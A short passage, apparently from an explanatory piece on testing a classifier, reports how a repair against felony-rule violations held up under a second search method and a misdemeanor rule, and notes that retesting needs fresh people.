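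| Felony rule, different search, 300 queries each, 500 people | 42% | 37% |
| Misdemeanor rule (not used in the repair), one random change each, 3,000 people | 12% | 15% |

The repair has removed nearly all the felony violations that random changes produce, with little loss of accuracy. But the second search still finds a violation for more than a third of people, so the repair mostly protects against one search method. The classifier also does worse on the misdemeanor rule than before. If the developer now trains on these new violations, the next retest will need different people, because the people in this test will have been used in the repair.
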